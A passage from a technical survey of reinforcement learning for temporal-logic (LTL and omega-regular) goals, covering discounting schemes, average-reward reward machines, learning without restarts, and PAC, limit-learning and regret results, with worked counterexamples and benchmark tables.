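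The second task was set in a nursery. The robot had to keep going back and forth between its charger and a baby, stay out of a danger zone, and notify an adult if it woke the baby by bumping into the wall. The automaton for this goal has 47 states, and the product has 940. The robot learned a policy for this task too.

Hahn and colleagues later related the two factors to ζ. If a learning algorithm multiplies all later rewards by an ordinary discount factor γ at every step, and also by ζ at accepting steps, the combined factor at accepting steps is β = ζγ. In this reading, ζ makes the reward represent the goal, and γ only helps the algorithm converge.

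### What learning loses without the ordinary discount

Setting γ to 1 removes the discount on ordinary steps. This matches the goal most closely, but the Bellman equation may then have more than one solution, and learning algorithms depend on it having only one. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The Bellman equation is the system of equations that values satisfy when this update changes nothing on average. The true values are always a solution, and they are the only one if every step has a discount factor below 1.

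*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. In the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and the agent never leaves either one. The Bellman equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − β + βV, whose only solution is V = 1. For the rejecting state it is V = V, which is true for every number. If the estimate for the rejecting state is 2, the agent will choose the action that leads there, and further experience will not correct the estimate.

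Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and correct if every state in a rejecting recurrent class has value zero. A designer who knows the full MDP can set those values to zero. A learning agent does not know which states they are, so the natural precaution is to start all estimates at zero.

Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that this precaution is enough for one kind of calculation. If the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known, repeated updates from zero converge to the true values even when γ is 1. Ordinary states have no discount of their own, but runs from them either reach an accepting state, where β shrinks the error, or end in a rejecting class, where the estimate is already right. Let n be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes, and let ε be the smallest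 positive transition probability. Over every n + 1 updates, the largest error shrinks at least by the factor

1 − (1 − β)εⁿ.

In this worst case, the error shrinks very slowly. With ten such states, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.99, eleven updates are guaranteed to reduce it by only one part in a trillion. In Xuan and Wang's small example, it shrank by 1% every two or three updates. They left Q-learning, where the policy changes as the estimates do, for future work.

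Q-learning can get stuck on an overestimate even when its estimates start at zero. Hahn and colleagues describe a state with two actions, in the version where only the final state gives a reward and ζ is 0.5. Action *a* is accepting but may lead to a dead end, and action *b* leaves the agent where it is. A lucky series of wins with *a* pushes its estimate towards 1. If the agent then tries *b* several times, the estimate for *b* rises towards the estimate for *a*. The estimate for *b* can then never fall, because *b* leads back to the same state, whose best estimate is at least as high as *b*'s. The true value is below 3/4. With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the estimates can grow without limit, although no policy in this example has any chance of meeting the goal.

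The remedy is to restore a very slight discount on every step. For each finite MDP, every discount factor close enough to 1 gives a policy that is also optimal without discounting. But the known general guarantee is of little practical use. Even for an MDP with four states and transition probabilities that are fractions with numerators and denominators up to 10, it requires a discount factor within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1.

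Hahn and colleagues used 0.99999 and compared four schemes on 11 of their test models. They tried many settings of ζ, the learning rate and other parameters, in 207,900 runs that took more than 100 days of processor time. For each model and scheme, they kept the settings whose learned value was within 5% of the highest achievable reward, as estimated from the runs, and reported the fastest. They then used a model checker to see whether the resulting policy's satisfaction probability was within 1% of the highest.

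| Scheme | Models, out of 11, where the fastest setting failed the check | Seconds to learn a grid with random wind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only in the final state | 6 | 52.3 |
| Reward of 1 per accepting step, run may end | 7 | 56.6 |
| Discount only at accepting steps | 2 | 4.3 |
| Reward of 1 per accepting step, nothing else | 0 | 67.6 |

The times are for settings that passed the check. On most models the first and third schemes took similar times, and Hahn and colleagues conclude that the two perform about equally well. The third was more reliable because its rewards vary less from run to run. With the second scheme, Q-learning overestimated values by a factor of up to about 3.5.

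One of the models in the last row was the risky grid world, where the risky route had a 0.9 chance of success and the simple reward favours the wrong policy. Q-learning still found the right policy, so it had not converged to the policy with the highest reward. The simple reward's apparent success is therefore consistent with the standard example.

### Giving later successes more weight

With a fixed ζ, an agent's first success earns the largest reward, although it is the weakest evidence that the run will keep succeeding. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) adds a counter to the product to track the run's accepting visits, up to a cap K. The reward R for a visit can depend on the counter, and the discount factor after the visit is 1 − R. In terms of the lottery, later tickets have better odds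 than the first ones. A run that never stops succeeding still earns a total of 1 if ordinary steps have no discount.

In the experiments, the reward rises in equal steps from 0 to a maximum U. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, a run that fails after ten visits earns about 0.37, compared with 0.65 under a constant reward of 0.1. If K is 0, the reward is constant and the scheme is the same as the one with two discount factors, where β = 1 − U.

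Shao and Kwiatkowska also try to answer the question that Hahn and colleagues left open, how to choose the parameters. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting recurrent class. They state that U = 1/C is small enough, together with a matching γ. But this rule leaves out δ, the gap between the best policy and the next best. Suppose the reward is constant, which their theorem allows, and a policy always fails after exactly C visits. With ordinary steps undiscounted, it earns

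1 − (1 − 1/C)ᶜ (with exponent C),

which is above 0.63 for every C. The agent would choose this policy over one that succeeds 60% of the time.

When C is unknown, they suggest replacing it with the number of states divided by the smallest positive transition probability. This estimate can be far too low. In a row of ten states, for example, suppose the first is accepting and a fair coin at each state sends the agent either one place forward or back to the first. Moving forward from the tenth state leads to a dead end. The agent fails only after ten heads in a row, so it visits the first state 1,024 times on average, but the suggested bound is 11/0.5 = 22. With a constant reward of 1/22 and no discount on ordinary steps, the agent would score about 0.98 even though it is certain to fail eventually. The counter is a sensible way to reduce the reward for early successes, but the designer still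 needs to know more about the environment than these rules imply.

Shao and Kwiatkowska ran each method 100 times on three problems and used a model checker to calculate the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies. In the first problem, a tempting row of accepting states ends in a trap, while the right route leads through a gate that opens only by chance. Learning on this problem was faster and more stable with the counter than with the schemes of Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. In a sensitivity test on the same problem, U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9 led to the wrong policy, and the value of K made little difference.

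Much of the improvement on the other problems came from a second idea, which Voloshin and colleagues also use. The designer knows the automaton fully, even if the environment is unknown, so after each real step the agent can work out what would have happened from every other automaton state and learn from those imagined steps too. On a slippery frozen lake with 64 cells, the agent reached the optimal policy this way after about 150,000 steps, while the earlier methods had hardly begun to improve after 1,200,000. On an office floor with icy patches, learning converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with imagined steps alone and 27.5 with both.

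Voloshin and colleagues found a similar benefit in four of their five tests, some with continuous movement. But they compared eventual discounting with and without imagined steps, so their results are not evidence that eventual discounting itself beats ordinary discounting in practice. In the continuous environments, they had to judge by eye whether the agent met the goal, because there was no known method for calculating the satisfaction probability there.

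Shao's Oxford thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, presents the counter and the imagined steps again, with the same three test problems. It argues that earlier methods with guarantees are impractical because it is unclear how to set their parameters and they need too many samples.

Eventual discounting also gives the agent no incentive to succeed quickly. A robot that returns to the gate every four steps has the same value as one that returns every four million steps. For this reason, Jackermeier and Abate do not use eventual discounting to train DeepLTL, although they consider it the right formulation when only the satisfaction probability matters.

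## Average reward that pays for commitment instead of frequency

Eventual discounting ranks the two policies of the standard example correctly, but the designer still has to choose a parameter whose right value depends on unknown transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), the source of the petrol-station example, presents a method without such a parameter. Its reward machine identifies routines that meet the goal if the agent repeats them forever. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step of such a routine, including the steps on which nothing good happens, and stops giving rewards if the agent departs from the routine.

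In the standard example, walking round the ring is one routine and staying in the bright state is another. The safe policy averages 1, however long the ring is. The risky policy averages 1 if it lands in the bright state and 0 if it lands in the dark one, so its expected average is 0.5. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the safe policy averaged 0.1 and the risky policy averaged 0.5 in expectation.

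### One action for each state

A simpler rule that gives 1 for every step inside an accepting end component fails, even though a run can meet the goal only by settling in one. Le and colleagues show this with a two-state example. In state 0 the agent can stay or move to state 1, and from state 1 it must move back. The goal is to visit state 1 infinitely often. The two states with all their actions form an accepting end component, so an agent that stays in state 0 forever would earn 1 at every step without meeting the goal. The patrol robot could do the same by charging at the dock forever.

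Their remedy is the accepting simple end component, which has exactly one action for each state. An agent that follows these actions has no choices left, and it can get from every state in the component to every other. With probability 1 it visits all of them infinitely often, including an accepting one. (Le and colleagues use Rabin automata, so an accepting component must also avoid every state that the relevant Rabin pair allows only finitely often.)

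Every accepting end component contains a simple one, and the proof doubles as a procedure for finding it:

1. Pick a state s that has more than one action, and find a path from s to an accepting state that does not pass through s again on the way.
2. Keep the first action of that path and delete one of the other actions at s.
3. Delete every state that the agent can no longer reach from s. The remaining states still have a route back to s, because such a route does not need the deleted action.
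4. Repeat until each state has one action.

For the patrol robot and the goal GF gate, the procedure can start with the dock, the hall, the gate and all the actions that keep the robot among them. At the dock it deletes *charge*. At the gate it can delete either *watch*, which leaves the patrol circuit, or *return*, which leaves only the gate.

### When the designer knows which transitions are possible

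A designer who knows which transitions have positive probability can find the simple components without knowing how large the probabilities are. Le and colleagues list enough of these components to cover every state of the product that belongs to a simple component. Where components on the list overlap, the earliest one determines the prescribed action.

The reward machine has the states of the goal's automaton plus one extra state, *off*. It gives 1 for each step from a state in a listed component and 0 for every other step. If the agent is in a listed component and takes an action other than the prescribed one, the machine moves to *off* and gives 0 forever.

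For the patrol robot, the patrol circuit alone covers the dock, the hall and the gate, so the list needs only one entry.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability of GF gate | Average with 1 per step at the gate | Average with this machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then patrol | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| Bridge, then guard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ford, then patrol | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.7 |

The 0 looks like a mistake, since guarding meets the goal exactly as well as patrolling. But *watch* is not the prescribed action at the gate, so the rewards stop. This does no harm, because an optimality-preserving translation only requires that every policy with the highest reward is optimal for the goal. Le and colleagues prove this with two inequalities:

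- For every policy, average reward ≤ satisfaction probability.
- For every policy π there is a policy π′ such that the satisfaction probability of π ≤ the average reward of π′.

Together they imply that the highest average reward equals the highest satisfaction probability, S*. A policy with average reward S* has a satisfaction probability of at least S*, so it is optimal. Likewise, a policy whose average reward is within ε of S* has a satisfaction probability within ε of S*.

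The average never exceeds the satisfaction probability. While the agent follows the prescribed actions, it either stays in its current component or moves to one earlier on the list, and it can move up the list only finitely many times. So once the agent enters a listed component, it either eventually follows one component's actions forever or departs from them, which turns the rewards off. Every run therefore averages exactly 1 or 0, and those that average 1 meet the goal with probability 1.

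For the other inequality, let π′ follow π until it first reaches a listed component and take the prescribed actions from then on. The average reward of π′ is then its probability of reaching a listed component. This probability is the same under π, because the two policies agree until that first arrival. It is at least π's probability of success, because a successful run settles in an accepting end component and visits the simple component inside it.

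It is unclear whether a designer can always compute this list in polynomial time, but Le and colleagues give a variant for which this is possible. Standard graph algorithms find the largest accepting end components, and the deletion procedure then finds one simple component inside each. For the patrol robot, this might select the gate with *watch*. The robot would earn nothing at the dock or in the hall, but it would spend only a finite time there, which does not affect the average.

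### A machine that records transitions

A designer who does not know which transitions are possible cannot make the list in advance. The general version of the machine therefore keeps a record of the transitions observed so far, and it calculates the components as if the record were complete. It also has a flag that is on or off. After each step, it applies these rules:

- If the transition is new, add it to the record and turn the flag on.
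- If the transition is already on record and the flag is off, leave it off.
- If the transition is already on record and the flag is on, turn it off only if the agent was in a component and did not take the prescribed action.

The reward is 1 if the flag is on and the agent is in a component, and 0 otherwise. A new transition turns the flag back on because it can change which components exist and therefore which actions are prescribed.

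The record handles a case in which no memoryless reward worked. In this case, action *b* keeps the agent at the start with probability p₂ and otherwise takes it on a short trip with one good event. Staying at the start should earn 0 if p₂ is 1, but it should earn 1 if p₂ is 0.999999, because the trips then recur forever. An agent cannot distinguish these environments until the first trip, so the machine gives 0 for staying until then and 1 soon afterwards. When p₂ is 0.999999, the first trip takes a million steps on average to occur, but this delay does not change the long-run average.

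An incomplete record can also make the machine give rewards it should not. The previous section described a state in which every step is accepting but leads to a dead end with probability q. Until the agent reaches the dead end, the record contains only the loop, which looks like an accepting component, so the machine gives 1 per step. With q = 0.001, this lasts about 1,000 steps on average. For every q above 0, the agent eventually reaches the dead end and earns nothing more, so its long-run average is 0, which is correct. With fading weights, ζ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the same policy scored 0.91.

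More generally, an agent that repeats a routine forever will, with probability 1, observe every transition the routine can produce. If its rewards never stop, the component it has settled in is real, so the average reward still cannot exceed the satisfaction probability.

The proof of the other inequality depends on which actions are on record. The policy π′ now copies π until it first reaches a simple component of the true product, and then follows that component's actions. Since π′ has never tried any other action in those states, the machine has no alternative to prescribe. Switching later can stop the rewards. If the patrol robot completes many rounds before staying at the gate, both *return* and *watch* are on record, and the rewards stop if the machine prescribes *return*. A robot that guards from its first arrival never puts *return* on record, and it averages 0.9.

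The two inequalities give the paper's main theorem, that every omega-regular goal has an optimality-preserving translation to average reward with a reward machine.

### Reading states instead of labels

This does not contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues that no abstract reward machine with average reward works for GF good. An abstract machine reads only labels, so on a long enough ring it cannot distinguish most of the lap from a dead end. Le and colleagues' machine can make this distinction because it reads states and actions, but the designer must build a new one for each set of states and actions.

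The drawback is the machine's size. If the possible transitions are known, the machine for GF gate needs three states, two to record whether the robot has just arrived at the gate and one called *off*. Otherwise, the machine must allow for every possible record. The patrol robot has eight pairs of a place and an action, and each could lead to any of five places, so there are 40 conceivable transitions and 2⁴⁰ possible records, about a trillion. In general, the machine's size grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions.

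A program can keep one list of observed transitions, extending it at most 40 times in a run, instead of storing a trillion states. But the learner's estimates depend on the state, which includes this list, so each new transition can move the learner to a part of the product where it has no estimates yet.

Le and colleagues report no experiments, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) notes that the approach has no implementation. Another obstacle is that most algorithms for learning average reward assume that the agent can undo its mistakes. The new product generally violates this assumption, even if the environment satisfies it, because the record never shrinks. The next section covers a learning algorithm from Le and colleagues that doesn't need the assumption.

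*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) does not need it either, but its algorithms must be given the set of possible transitions. A designer who has that set can use the small machine instead of the exponential one, so the two results should combine well.

### Learning without restarts

*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) keeps the machine small by restricting the environments and the goals. The environment must be communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. The goal must be an absolute liveness goal, which means a successful run still succeeds after any finite beginning is added to it.

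The goal "*a* holds now, or *b* holds at some point" is not an absolute liveness goal. A run that starts with *a* and never reaches *b* meets it, but adding a first step where neither holds makes the run fail. In LTL, a goal φ that some run can meet is an absolute liveness goal exactly when it is equivalent to F φ. A designer can therefore turn any achievable goal φ into an absolute liveness goal by weakening it to F φ, which requires the agent to start meeting φ at some point.

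The agent receives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, so its reward still depends on how often it makes them. This does no harm when no failure is permanent. The method does not cover the standard example, because the agent cannot leave the dark state.

The automaton can still cause permanent failure. For the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), it has to guess whether *a* will eventually become permanently true or permanently false, and it cannot revise the guess. Even if the agent can move freely in the environment, the product has no path from the states for one guess to the states for the other. Earlier methods avoid this problem by dividing training into episodes and resetting both the environment and the automaton after each one. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but someone may have to carry a real robot back to its starting position.

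The penalised reset described earlier solves this problem without restarts, because it resets the automaton without moving the agent. After the last reset, the automaton checks the rest of the run as if it had just begun. If it accepts the rest, the whole run meets the goal, because adding earlier steps to a run that meets the goal can't make it fail. The reset also makes the product communicating. From any state, the agent can travel to its original starting place and reset the automaton, which returns it to the product's initial state. From there it can reach every other state in use.

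In the implementation, the automaton also resets automatically, with the same penalty, when it can no longer reach an accepting transition. This saves the learner from spending time in hopeless states.

They train the agent with Differential Q-learning, an algorithm that needs no discount factor. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward along with the usual estimate for each action. After every step it computes

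error = reward − r̄ + best estimate in the next state − estimate for the action just taken,

and it adds a small multiple of the error to the action's estimate and to r̄. For communicating MDPs, r̄ converges to the best average reward under some further conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues on ten communicating models. In one test, each method had to learn from a single run without restarts. For each method and model, they drew 200 random parameter settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. Their own method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 on every model under at least some settings, while the other two methods failed on many models under all settings. This is good evidence that the other two methods depend on restarts,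 but it does not show that the new method is easy to tune, since a few successful settings out of 200 would be enough for this result.

In another test, Kazemi and colleagues allowed the two earlier methods to restart. They tuned all three methods by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal.

| Model | States in the environment | States in the product | Kazemi and colleagues, no restarts (seconds) | Hahn and colleagues, restarts (seconds) | Bozkurt and colleagues, restarts (seconds) |
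|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 64 | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 130 | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 4 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 72 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
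| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three models and tied on one. On *frozenSmall* it was ten times as fast as the next fastest, but on *doublegrid* it took about five times as long as either of the others. Kazemi and colleagues call it competitive, which seems fair, especially since it had to continue from wherever its mistakes led, while the other two could restart.

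The times do not include tuning. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight of the models, but the penalty was 2 on *doublegrid* and 150 on *adverse*.

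## What can be learned from samples

In many experiments, a model checker used the exact transition probabilities to confirm that the learned policy was optimal. An agent with only samples can estimate these probabilities but never knows them exactly. For long-run goals, even a tiny error in these estimates can make the difference between certain success and certain failure.

### A leak of one in a million

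Suppose an agent goes round a loop of good states. At each step it leaves the loop with probability p, after which it never reaches a good state again. If p is 0, the agent stays in the loop forever and meets both GF good and FG good. If p is one in a million, its chance of staying for t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows, so it fails both goals with probability 1. Yet in 99% of samples of 10,000 steps, the agent never leaves the loop, and the sample can't be distinguished from one where p is 0.

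| Leak per step | Probability of staying for ever | Chance of no leak in 10,000 steps | Discounted reward at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.99 | 99.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.37 | 99.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | almost 0 | 50.25 |

In the last column, the agent earns 1 for each step that starts in the loop, for a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). A leak of one in a million barely changes this value because discounting gives almost no weight to the steps by which the leak is likely to occur. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an error in the model misplaces at most a probability d for each action, the discounted value of any policy changes by at most γd/(1 − γ)². For the leak of one in a million, this bound is 0.0099, almost exactly the true difference. Average reward has no such bound, and it drops from 1 to 0, as does the probability of meeting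 the goal.

Alur and colleagues give an example in which a slightly wrong model leads to the worst possible policy. An agent must stay safe forever. In the true environment, staying put is always safe and jumping is always fatal. In the wrong model, staying put becomes unsafe with probability d per step, and a jump leads to permanent safety with probability d. The best policy in the wrong model is to jump at once, because an agent that stays put will eventually fail. That policy is certain to fail in the true environment, however small d is.

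They conclude that no translation of safety into discounted reward can guarantee that a policy with nearly optimal reward has a nearly optimal chance of meeting the goal. This holds even for translations that add states or end runs at random, provided that each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one. A translation made without knowing the transition probabilities turns the true environment and the wrong model into almost the same reward problem, so the best policy for one is nearly optimal for the other, even though the goal requires opposite choices in the two.

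### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, allows for bad luck and small errors. The user chooses ε and δ, and after N samples the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee exist for discounted reward.

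Yang and colleagues prove that no PAC (probably approximately correct) learning algorithm exists for long-run goals. Their simplest case has a state g with two actions, each of which leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action leads to a state h and the other to a state q, and the agent then stays there forever. The goal is to reach h. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action leads to h.

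1. Until the agent has seen an exit from g, both versions produce the same samples with the same probabilities.
2. The best policy succeeds with probability 1 in each version, but any one policy's two success probabilities add up to at most 1. No policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both versions if ε is below 1/2. An agent that has seen no exit must return a bad policy at least half the time in one of the versions.
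3. The chance that N samples contain no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in one version the algorithm fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.
4. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 samples if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The requirement grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. This holds even if the agent can sample any state and action on demand, without having to reach the state first.

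The argument applies to GF good and FG good if g and h are good and q is bad. The agent eventually leaves g with probability 1, so it meets either goal exactly when it ends up in h. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL goal except those that are always settled within some fixed number of steps. One exception is "good for the next 100 steps", which has a PAC algorithm because it reduces to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps.

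Alur and colleagues independently prove that safety has no PAC algorithm. In their example, an agent can stay in one room or move permanently to another, and exactly one of the rooms has a tiny leak. If an algorithm may return at most N bad policies, most of its first 2N + 1 policies must be good. But if the leak is small enough, the agent will probably not encounter it in that time. Most of those policies would then have to be good whichever room leaks, but no policy is good in both cases. Since average reward can express safety, it has no PAC algorithm either.

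Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including the scheme with two discount factors, on the environment with g, h and q. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. In each case the chance of learning a good policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but a smaller p required more samples. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples how likely the agent is to have learned a good policy.

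They conjecture that schemes with an adjustable parameter have a PAC guarantee for their own relaxed objective if the parameter is fixed. The conjecture is false for the scheme in which accepting transitions end the run with probability 1 − ζ. If only steps in h are accepting, the agent reaches the final state if and only if it reaches h, whatever ζ is, so the same proof applies. The conjecture is more plausible for schemes that discount every step.

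### What the learner would have to know

One way to restore the guarantee is to give the agent a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand after 688 attempts. The agent can therefore learn which transitions are possible, work out the end components, and estimate how likely it is to reach the accepting ones.

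Knowing only which transitions are possible is not enough. Suppose that both actions in g can lead to either h or q, but one leads to h in 90% of exits and the other in 10%. Swapping the two actions leaves the set of possible transitions unchanged, so the agent still has to wait about 1/p steps for its first clue. An early algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu (2014) uses knowledge of which transitions are possible, but Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to settle.

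*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines the ε-recurrence time of a fixed memoryless policy as the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies. If a run can never leave a loop, two laps are enough. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million, because the only recurrent class is now outside the loop.

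If T is known, a run of T steps is usually long enough to show where the infinite run will end up. An agent can therefore estimate a fixed policy's satisfaction probability by making many such runs and counting how many appear to have settled in an accepting class. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 600 runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with probability at least 0.9.

Finding a good policy also requires exploration. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has sampled the pair k times, and assumes that unknown pairs lead straight to success. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the model. Because of the optimistic assumption, the agent tends to try actions it has not sampled enough. The algorithm stops when every state-action pair its policy can reach within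 T steps is known. The policy it returns is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets k at about 71 million samples for each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, although the theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of optimal with probability 0.9. They suggest that k is larger than necessary in practice.

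A user who knows only the smallest transition probability can still bound T by

2n × log(ε/2) / log(1 − pⁿ),

where n is the number of states and p the smallest probability. For this grid, with p = 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion instead of 19. The smallest probability is therefore enough in principle, but the recurrence time can be far more useful to know.

### Learning in the limit

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still aim to learn in the limit, which means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the policies it returns converge to the highest possible value. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm does this for all LTL goals. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues prove that one does.

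Their algorithm first addresses average reward and works in rounds. In round k it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

- discount factor 1 − 1/k
- accuracy 1/k
- failure probability 1/k².

This works because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so every one that falls short of the best average does so by at least some fixed amount Δ. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, such a policy's discounted value falls short by about Δ/(1 − γ), which is Δk in round k. This shortfall grows while the permitted error 1/k shrinks, so from some round on, every successful round returns a policy with the best average. The failure probabilities 1/k² have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

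Le and colleagues state the key lemma for all memoryless policies, but the argument works only for deterministic ones. Suppose an agent in a loop that earns the maximum reward can also exit permanently to a state that earns none, and the policy from round k exits with probability 1/k³ at each step. This policy's discounted value is within 1/k of the best, so it passes the test in every round, but its average reward is always 0. Using a PAC algorithm that returns deterministic policies fixes this.

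Combined with their reward machine, which records the transitions seen so far, the algorithm learns every omega-regular goal in the limit, but this can take a long time. One example is the earlier choice between a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a door that takes 1,000 steps to open on average. If the agent earns 1 per step after reaching the goal, the discounted value of waiting exceeds that of gambling only after about 9,000 rounds. The agent also cannot determine when it has passed the last bad round.

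Palasamudram and colleagues guess the smallest transition probability instead of using rewards and discount factors. Others had suggested guessing how long the environment takes to settle, but Le and colleagues point out that this time depends on the required accuracy, so it is unclear how to tighten the guess and the accuracy together. The smallest transition probability does not have this problem because it does not depend on the accuracy.

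The algorithm is for reachability. For other omega-regular goals, the target is the set of product states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. This set depends only on which transitions are possible. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every positive transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it also uses 1/2ᵏ as its permitted error and failure probability. It simulates runs and builds a conservative model from them. It then merges each end component into a single state and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target. Without the merging, the upper bounds could stay too high forever.

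Two thresholds determine when the policies become reliable. Once 1/2ᵏ is no larger than the true smallest probability, enough simulations in each stage give a PAC guarantee. If that probability is one in a million, the algorithm reaches this first threshold at stage 20. Once 1/2ᵏ is also below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, any policy within the permitted error must be optimal. From then on, stage k returns an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

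The second threshold can come much later. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on any nonzero gap when the transition probabilities are fractions. For ten states, two actions and a common denominator of 10, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and 1/2ᵏ falls below that only at stage 193. The algorithm does not require either threshold as input, but a user needs them to know when to stop.

They understate Le and colleagues' result by describing it as convergence in value only. That theorem also guarantees that every policy is optimal from some round on. Their real advances are an implemented algorithm and thresholds that depend on properties of the environment.

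The algorithm was run ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The success probability of the learned policies settled at a median of stage 2 and a mean of stage 2.3. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm found good policies long before it could confirm they were good. The theorem does not explain this early success, because at stage 2 the assumed smallest probability and the permitted error are both 0.25. The success may owe more to easy benchmarks. On one of them, Zeroconf, the highest success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

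### Counting failures during learning

A robot that learns on the job also needs a limit on how badly it does in the meantime. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this by regret. If v* is the highest satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

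They call an algorithm regret-free if R(K)/K tends to zero, where R(K) is the total regret after K episodes. The name is a little misleading, since the total regret can keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than K. With high probability, the regret of their algorithm grows roughly as √K, but the user must supply a lower bound on the smallest transition probability.

The algorithm learns which transitions are possible and turns the goal into reaching accepting end components while avoiding non-accepting ones. In each episode it follows the best policy for the most favourable model consistent with its data. An episode ends when the agent reaches an accepting component or a deadline passes. If the agent reaches a non-accepting component first, it returns to the start and tries again. Without the deadline, an agent whose policy cannot succeed would keep trying for ever.

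The published step for classifying components is wrong for eventual stability. It rejects any maximal end component containing a state that a Rabin pair allows only finitely often. For the patrol robot and FG gate, the largest component contains the dock, the hall and the gate, so the method rejects it, even though the robot could stay at the gate for ever. The usual remedy is to remove the forbidden states for each Rabin pair, then look for end components among the remaining states.

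An agent with low regret can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose that in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on it uses a policy that is certain to fail, and in all others it uses an optimal policy. After K episodes it has used the bad policy at most √K times, so its average regret tends to zero. A PAC guarantee of the kind that Alur and colleagues use would rule this out, because it limits the total number of times the agent uses a bad policy. Learning in the limit would rule it out too, but it allows any number of failures before the policies become good, whereas a regret bound limits the number in the first K episodes.

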